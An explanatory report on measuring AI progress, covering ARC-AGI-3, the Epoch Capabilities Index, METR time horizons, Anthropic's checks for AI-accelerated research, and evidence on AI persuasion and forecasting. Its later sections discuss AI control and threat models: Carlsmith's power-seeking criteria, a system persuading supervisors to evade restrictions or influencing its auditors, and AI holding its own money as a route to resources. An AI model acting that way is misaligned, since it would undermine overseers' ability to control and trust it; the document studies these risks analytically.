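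Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the 99.9 per cent score depends on special software that other developers can't use. This is a good reason to compare models on the standard harness, but a weaker objection to comparing Astra with people, because people also keep their train of thought from one move to the next. The objection would be stronger if the harness were designed for a particular game. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness was designed for and zero on an unfamiliar one. Astra's memory features are not specific to any game.

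ARC Prize also compared how many actions people and Astra needed. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions for each level, counting only people who completed that level. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels. It therefore learned these games more efficiently than a typical successful player, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

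The Policy Lab's forecasts started from 1 September, two days before Astra's release, and in most of its runs AI reached expert level on fluid intelligence in spring 2027. Astra's result shows that the gap between AI and people on one demanding test can almost disappear within six months. It doesn't show that AI has already reached expert level, because the human players were ordinary members of the public.

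### Whether AI's profile will become even

ARC-AGI-3 is the third benchmark in its series. Its designers look for tasks that people can do and AI can't, and they look for new ones when AI catches up. A benchmark on which people are far ahead is therefore little evidence of how many such gaps remain. A fast rise in AI scores on it is also limited evidence about other gaps, because developers could practise on the public games for months before Astra's release.

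ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It points out that its games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model seems to be a genuine advance. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer.

AI's strengths are also growing, so its abilities can stay uneven even as its weaknesses shrink. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a news report that the proof "seems to be solid". In *AI #196*, published the same month, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, though that is one reader's judgement.

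Handling objects is a clearer remaining weakness. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine leading AI models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for steering it around a warehouse, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also succeeded every time at playing a toy piano. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, so a system could score 100 and still fail at both chores.

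Some of this weakness may come from the robot's controls. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, researchers gave Astra software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Without any change to the AI model, it went from standing three bottles upright in five of ten attempts to doing so in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

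## Can a single capability score be projected forward?

A single score describes AI models' capabilities fairly well, as long as the scale doesn't also include people. Forecasters can therefore score each model, plot the scores against release dates and extend the line. The best-known such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How the index works

Old and new models have few useful tests in common. A test that separated the models of 2020 is too easy for those of 2026, and the older models would score close to zero on today's hard tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by linking tests through the models that took several of them. If one model took an old test and a newer one, and another model took the newer test and a very recent one, we can estimate how the oldest and latest tests compare. Their formula resembles the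 Policy Lab's, but has one skill instead of four:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

- **C** is the model's capability.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent.
- **α** (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- **σ** (sigma) is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped like the curve in the Policy Lab's formula.

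Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Models with capabilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 then score 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent. The first two steps in capability each add 23 points to the score, but the last adds only 15, because the curve flattens near the top.

Researchers start with the scores and use a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce them most closely. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The calculation doesn't use release dates or information about computing power, so the steady rise in capability they found over time comes from the scores themselves.

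Researchers have to choose the zero and the unit of the capability scale, because the benchmark scores don't determine either. If we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, C − D stays the same and so do the predicted scores. The predictions also stay the same if we double every C and D and halve every slope. The makers of the Celsius scale faced a similar choice and used the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. On the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't make GPT-5 15 per cent more capable, since a different zero would give a different percentage.

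The relative sizes of two gaps don't depend on these choices, and Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. But Ho and colleagues estimated that capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less noticeable, and that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable because they are based on few scores.

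### Time horizons

METR measures progress in units that are easier to picture. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates how long a task has to be before the model fails half the time. This length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The formula is much like the one for the index:

probability of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

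Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. Task length replaces difficulty, and METR measures it by timing people instead of inferring it from the models' results.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, later reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

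Estimates of the doubling time depend on which years they cover. METR's January figures gave 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In later estimates, the UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic gave about four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

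In a year, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to 58 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 128 hours with a doubling time of four months, and 275 hours with a doubling time of 89 days. In 40-hour weeks, these forecasts range from about one and a half weeks of work to about seven.

### A forecast for October 2028

The best models in Ho and colleagues' data improved by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend by three years, to October 2028, and projected a capability score of about 4.4.

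To work out what a model at 4.4 could do, they converted capabilities into time horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60 per cent of the models that had METR results and tested it on the rest:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula fit well, accounting for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The typical single benchmark accounted for 62 per cent. Ho and colleagues used the formula to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

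However, the formula gives about 115,000 minutes for a capability of 4.4, not 17 weeks. We can check that its results are in minutes with GPT-5, whose capability of 2.65 gives 181, compared with METR's own figure of 214 minutes. The forecast is therefore 11 weeks of continuous time, or 48 weeks of 40 hours. The second reading makes more sense because METR times people while they work, so the forecast is for tasks that take a person nearly a year. To get 17 weeks of continuous time, the capability would have to be about 4.5.

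Small differences in the capability score change the horizon a lot because the formula is exponential. GPT-5's 2.65 plus three years of progress at 0.55 is 4.3, not 4.4, which reduces the horizon from 48 working weeks to 33. If we use the two ends of the interval for the yearly rate instead, the horizon ranges from 11 working weeks to 125.

The paper also gives two doubling times for the same trend, about 5 months in the main text and about 4 in a footnote. The footnote's figure matches the formula, in which an increase of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, or one doubling every 4.1 months. A doubling time of 5 months requires a rate of 0.45, the bottom of the interval. Over three years, the horizon grows by a factor of about 440 if it doubles every 4.1 months, and about 147 if it doubles every 5 months.

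Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive because it doesn't model what drives the trend. Part of the rise comes from developers using more computing power, and they estimate that better algorithms alone would add only about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at that rate, the best model in October 2028 would have a capability of about 3.55 and a horizon of two working weeks. The forecast could also be too low. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models appeared just then.

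So far the index has stayed close to the forecast. The projected rise of 0.55 units a year on the original scale equals about 13 to 16 points a year on the published one. This conversion uses the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is 20 points on the published scale and 0.68 or 0.84 units on the original, depending on the version of Sonnet. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, a score of 167, so the index rose by about 16 points a year between the two models. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

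The horizon part of the forecast is harder to check. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would raise the horizon from 214 minutes to about 38 hours, more than twice the length that METR can measure reliably. Epoch based the conversion on a comparison of weaker models, and no one can test whether it still holds until METR has longer tasks.

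### Order without distance

Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, argues that forecasters read far too much into such graphs. Lewis accepts that the measures put models roughly in the right order, but denies that they show how much better one model is than another. He therefore thinks we can't use them to tell whether AI progress is steady, slowing down or speeding up.

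Lewis distinguishes two steps, one from a test result to what the test measures, and another from there to what we care about. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, even if the test is fairly poor. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50 per cent better, because both steps would have to be almost exact.

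The same three models can show steady or accelerating progress, depending on the scale. Suppose they come out a year apart and score 140, 150 and 160 on the ECI, a gain of 10 points each year. If every 5 points doubles the time horizon, their horizons might be 1, 4 and 16 hours. The horizon then grows by 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second, which is four times as fast. If we plot the logarithm of the horizon, the yearly gains are equal again. Lewis therefore regards the gentle line of the ECI and the steep curve of time horizons as essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes.

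Epoch AI's claim that its steps are equal depends on the logistic curve. In the earlier example, the models scored 27, 50 and 88 per cent, and the logistic curve made the second step twice as large as the first. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted the benchmark data about equally well. With that line, the second step in the example is 1.65 times as large, though the order of the three models is the same.

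Lewis admits that this particular choice makes little difference to the overall trend. His main evidence against using time horizons to measure capability is a comparison of two versions of Claude. He gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes, a gain of 426. If time horizons measured capability, this one update would be a greater advance than all previous progress in AI combined.

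METR's correction came between the first published figures for these two models and later ones, so it matters which figures we compare. METR's January table gave 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, so 293 may be a corrected value, and 719 matches the 12 hours that Anthropic was still citing in June. The comparison also holds with 320, because the gain is then 399 minutes, but it would narrowly fail if 719 still had to be cut by 20 per cent. The argument doesn't depend on these two models, though, because on any curve that doubles every six months, the last seven months add more than all the time before them.

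Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from how people do tasks. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need multiplies, and a less able person needs several times as long as an abler one. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired when both did tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. If human times behave like this, a steadily improving model's time horizon will grow exponentially. It also means that a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a certain kind of person.

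One reader of Lewis's post pointed out that even temperature isn't as simple as he implies. A degree near absolute zero is much harder to remove than a degree at room temperature, so physicists also have some choice about what counts as an equal step. Their scale is useful because it predicts things they care about. By that standard, Epoch AI's index needs no justification beyond its success at predicting other results, such as the R² of 0.85 for time horizons. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a "true" scale, but it justifies relying on the index only for the kinds of predictions that someone has checked.

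Another reader wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. But Epoch AI claims that the index has equal steps, and that a change in its slope indicates faster or slower progress. A third reader objected that the index and time horizons measure the same thing in different units, but Lewis argues this too.

### Does the order hold up?

Lewis's claim that order survives is easier to test. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) used results for individual tasks from 30 benchmarks to rank models without Epoch AI's index. For the 74 models that appear in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.84. With somewhat fewer models, it was 0.85 for coding and 0.84 for mathematics. The two rankings aren't fully independent; both use SWE-bench Verified, for example. Newer models also tend to beat older ones on almost any test, which makes agreement more likely.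 Still, the order doesn't seem to depend much on Epoch AI's particular data or formula.

Krsteski and colleagues also found that changing the scoring rule can greatly change AI systems' scores while barely changing their ranking. They rescored existing results from benchmarks that check each task in several ways. A strict rule gave a model credit only if it passed every check on a task, while a lenient rule gave credit for each check passed. On a benchmark of legal work, the average score was 0.2 per cent under the strict rule and 29 per cent under the lenient one, but the two rules ranked the systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.975. That benchmark covered only five systems, but the correlation was 0.986 on an office-work benchmark with 18.

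The two rules lead to completely different conclusions about how far AI has come in legal work, but to nearly the same choice of which system to use.

### Benchmarks built around current models

Smoothly stretching the vertical axis can bend a straight line into a curve, so it can make a gradual acceleration appear or disappear. It can't do this to a sudden acceleration, because if the slope suddenly doubles on the ECI, it also doubles at that moment on any smoothly stretched version. A critic who attributes a sudden acceleration to the scale has to find something in the scale itself that changed abruptly.

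The index has such a corner in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models later that year. Lewis offers another explanation, that the tests changed at about the same time. Benchmark makers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks that reasoning models do best.

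Suppose models improve by a steady 10 points a year at reasoning and 2 at everything else. If half the tests are about reasoning, the average score rises by 6 points a year. If benchmark makers then add tests until four-fifths are about reasoning, the average starts rising by 8.4 points a year, even though the models are improving at the same rates as before.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Benchmark makers need to separate the models they want to compare, so they design benchmarks around what current models can almost do. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are unsaturated and widely used, which also ties its choice to current models. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, so the same gain in capability raises the score more. The index is supposed to correct for steeper slopes, but it can do so only by assuming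 that every benchmark's scores follow the same kind of S-shaped curve.

METR's time horizons also show faster progress from 2024, and Epoch AI has cited this as support for the acceleration in the index. Lewis thinks both may have the same flaw. METR's task suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress speeds up at roughly the point where models move from one set to the other. A modest improvement on short tasks can look like a much larger one on long tasks, if a long task is treated as a series of short steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent per step it completes the task 36 per cent of the time.

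METR fits a single curve to both sets, which also has the strange effect that succeeding at more short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. If we change all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its estimated horizon falls by about 25 per cent. Those failures flatten the curve, so removing them makes it steeper, and it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls his explanation of the apparent acceleration in 2024 far from conclusive. The new benchmarks would also have steeper slopes if the models really had accelerated and the index had handled the change correctly. WeirdML, a single benchmark to which his explanation shouldn't apply, showed no acceleration, but one benchmark is weak evidence. He does show that the index and the time horizons are not independent evidence.

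### Looking for AI that speeds up AI

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and the company looks for a doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. An index that rises steadily seems suited to detecting this, because a doubling of the pace should double its slope.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting acceleration. The method fits two straight lines that meet at a break point and raises an alarm if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. With a moderate amount of random noise, it detected a true doubling within two to three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still raised an alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. If a real acceleration happened in one period out of five and the method never missed it, only 40 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. On the real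 data, the line after the April 2024 break was 1.95 times as steep as the line before it, just below the threshold for an alarm.

In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied a similar test to its own version of the index. It combined Epoch AI's data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. It then compared the slope before and after each of its three previous leading models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the report, lists the slopes:

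| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The steepest slope is a line between just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Taken literally, it means that two months brought more than eight months of normal progress, and *Over eight months of progress in two* asked whether this was the start of a faster trend. But Mythos Preview's score is very uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it, and Anthropic warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with nearly 6 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 doesn't count in the slope test, which only includes models that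 beat the previous best.

Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up before Mythos Preview, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace:

1. The people who had made the main advances said in interviews that they had done so without much help from AI.
2. A slope that ends at Mythos Preview can only reflect help from earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet helped to build anything.
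3. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would be less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much help as staff reported.
4. When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions, they turned out to be smaller than people had first thought.

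None of these reasons comes from the index, and even a perfect index couldn't replace them, because a steeper line would look the same whether the cause was AI assistance, a clever human idea or a larger computer. Anthropic considers the interviews its most direct evidence, but also says they are the evidence it can least substantiate in public. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

Later models brought no clear further change. Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross its threshold for acceleration. In September, it put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on its index, above the old line but on roughly the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview. The 95 per cent interval, from 158.2 to 169, spans almost nine months of progress at the old rate of about 15 points a year, so one new model's score is weak evidence of a change of pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for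 Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, again reports no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI.

By November it was harder to tell whether the threshold had been crossed. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for an internal model somewhat more capable than the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold of 2, but Mowshowitz objected that the company couldn't be confident of this given METR's report. With an estimate so close to the threshold, a slope that comes out at 1.86 or 4.3 depending on the break point is little help in deciding whether the threshold has been crossed.

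### Which forecasts need equal steps

The objection to the vertical axis affects some forecasts much more than others.

| Forecast | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Next year's best model will beat this year's | Order |
| One developer will match another's current model within six months | Order and dates |
| The ECI will reach 180 in 2027 | A trend that continues on the index |
| A model will complete a stated task by a stated date | A continuing trend and a tested link from the score to the task |
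| Progress will be faster next year than this year | Equal steps |
| AI will be ten times as capable by 2030 | Equal steps and a true zero |

Estimating the lag between two developers requires only a ranking of models and their release dates. The lag is the time between the follower's latest release and the leader's first release of a model at least as good. Ho and colleagues instead used distances on the scale. They found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, and concluded from the yearly trend that the leading developers were probably only months apart.

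A forecaster can predict a date without a true measure of capability, but must know on which scale the trend is straight. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6's was about 720 six months later. If horizons grow by a fixed number of minutes every six months, the best model in February 2027 will have a horizon of 29 hours. If they grow by a fixed multiple, it will be 136 hours. We can't tell from two models which is right, but the longer record clearly favours a fixed multiple.

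At 14 to 16 points a year, the ECI would rise from 167 to 180 by about the summer of 2027. This prediction can be tested even if a point doesn't always stand for the same amount of capability, but it covers only benchmark scores. Forecasting dangerous AI also requires an estimate of what a model at 180 could do, which can't come from the index alone because nobody has tested such a model. It is safer to track the specific ability in question, such as breaking into computer networks, and use the index as a rough check.

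Better units wouldn't make a trend last, either. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI's progress because people already know what money is worth. Dollars also have equal steps and a true zero. But one of his readers noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its present rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

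## How does capability differ from intelligence, and power from both?

Forecasters can estimate when AI could do great harm without saying how intelligent it will be. Many instead define their subject by the tasks that AI systems can do, or by what happens to the world as a result.

### Definitions by effects and by tasks

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't require ranking minds on a scale, and a system can meet it while lacking many human abilities. But because the definition refers to an effect on the world, testing a model isn't enough to show whether it is transformative. The same model might change a great deal if thousands of companies used it, but nothing if a government locked it away.

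The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a definition based on abilities in a 2021 report on AI that seeks power. The systems that concerned him meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
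- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is accurate enough to include what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

A program that designs drugs better than any chemist but only answers questions meets the first condition and not the second. If it also plans its own experiments, but its model of the world includes only molecules, it still fails the third. The first condition covers only some tasks, so a system can meet all three without outperforming people overall. It can also meet all three and have no power, for example because it runs on an isolated computer.

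### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose discussing capability and power instead of intelligence. They say that intelligence is not well defined as a way to compare species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They also think AI's effects on society depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

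Narayanan and Kapoor support this with human history. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. The difference comes from knowledge, tools, technology and large organisations such as governments. If people became so much more powerful without becoming biologically more intelligent, a ranking of minds is a poor guide to who will have power. AI is one more technology that people can use in this way. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

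Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the feared loss of control into two steps. In the first, AI systems become more capable and so gain power. In the second, that power leads to people losing control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on the second step and work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first step and keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

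Suppose a hospital has an AI system that plans treatments better than its doctors do. The hospital can let the system read patients' records but not change prescriptions, an approach security engineers call "least privilege". It can also log every recommendation and have software suspend the system automatically if the recommendations become unusual. Security engineers already use such methods for other software. The system would be more capable than the doctors at planning treatments but would have less power than any of them.

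Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where errors are costly. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

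*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a 2025 reply by the writer Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who forecast much faster progress. They think avoiding the word "intelligence" makes the subject less clear. Like Felten, they argue that some comparisons are obvious even without a single scale. Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, just as a jumbo jet is larger than a person. But this doesn't answer the argument about power, since a jumbo jet is also much larger than the pilot who steers it.

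### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict limits on what AI will be able to do better than people. They accept that people are too slow for some tasks. In chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than copy its moves. But they think few real-world mental tasks are like this. In many others, chance affects the outcome so much that some error is unavoidable, and they believe people already perform these tasks about as well as possible.

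Narayanan's slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, give examples of three kinds of limit. Chess players face computational limits, writers face intrinsic limits, and medical researchers face limits of knowledge. More computing power helps most directly with computational limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They say this applies "particularly" to teams of people, and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They also say they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience when persuading someone.

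The second prediction matters for control as well as capability. Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power, and a system that can talk its supervisors into anything could evade many restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control will be much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

### The evidence on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI systems and people persuade others. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again.

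The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved participants' ratings compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them. The coached debaters took part in the second experiment.

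| Human persuaders | Change in ratings (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI therefore moved opinions by about 13 points in the first experiment, roughly 55 per cent more than the elite debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of the participants who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

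The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much and how fast it can write. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion by text message thus appears to be an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas because few tasks need rapid calculation or fast reactions.

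These results count against the view that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. They don't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because participants give up nothing by moving a slider on a policy question. The last experiment came closer, finding that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test, in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies here. Researchers could test the prediction directly by offering participants £10 for one choice and £5 for another, and having the persuader argue for the £5 choice.

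The debaters also wrote their own messages. A debater who just pasted in the AI's replies would have done as well as the AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor could count this as a person acting with AI's help. But the person would add nothing, as in chess, and would have little control over the argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn of two shifts in power. Political campaigns with the best AI might defeat rivals who have a stronger case, and AI systems with harmful aims might influence the people who audit them. Power passes to whoever has access to the AI in the first case, and to the AI itself only in the second.

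### The evidence on forecasting

Research on forecasting fits the wording of the prediction better, but AI's lead is less clear. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters still beat AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Parity means that the difference is too small to detect statistically, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains.

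On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The Cup doesn't match the terms of the prediction. Its questions went well beyond geopolitics and included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best human forecasters, let alone a trained team of them. First place also depends partly on luck. If ten AI systems and ten people, all of equal skill, entered, an AI system would win half the time. Telling the Future describes recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than strict contests between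 people and AI. Its author works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so this caution goes against his interests.

In one respect, though, the Cup was a harder test for AI than the prediction required, because human forecasters already use AI for research and so had more than "simple automated tools".

Parity on ForecastBench is consistent with the prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than people, but we would also see parity for a while if AI were on its way past them. The two sides disagree about what happens next. If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can know in advance, AI's scores should level off just above theirs, and otherwise they should keep rising.

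The AI Futures Project argues that there is no reason to expect forecasting ability to stop at the human level, or even to think that there is a single human level. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. In 2010 they would have pointed to the best individual "superforecasters", and in 2020 to teams of them. A 2015 study described by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

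A commenter on the AI Futures Project's reply pointed out that runners can keep breaking records by smaller and smaller margins, so past improvement doesn't show that there is much room left. The AI Futures Project grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example, and that the limit of forecasting ability could be exactly at the level of today's best forecasters.

Planning also takes more than predicting events, because choosing between policies requires knowing what would happen under each one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there told Alexander that AI was probably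 still worse at these than the top superforecasters. So an AI system could win forecasting tournaments and still be a mediocre strategist.

### How capability can become power

Even if both predictions fail, people might still be able to keep capable AI systems from gaining power. This would be difficult because capability can turn into power in several ways, some of which don't require defeating anyone.

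One way to turn capability into power is to earn money. The company FutureSearch bets on a prediction market when its AI disagrees with the market's odds. Hindustan Times reports that the company's $100,000 portfolio grew by 6 per cent between June and early September 2026. The AI's ability to forecast thus earned money, which can buy computing power and other people's work. The company owns this money and can close the account at any time. But if an AI system controlled its own account, the same ability would give it resources.

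People can also hand over authority voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They expect that if a person has to approve every decision a fast AI system makes, the person will usually approve them without checking, or a less careful competitor will win. They recommend audits and monitoring, so that people can step in when something goes wrong without having to approve every decision.

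The AI Futures Project replies that cautious organisations won't determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to adopt official prediction tools, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions arranging it. In a survey of government employees, 51 per cent used AI daily or several times a week. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends most on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

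Using AI isn't the same as giving it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of influence, because an official could get a whole tariff policy from a single session. It would be more informative to know how often people reject AI's advice, which these figures don't measure.

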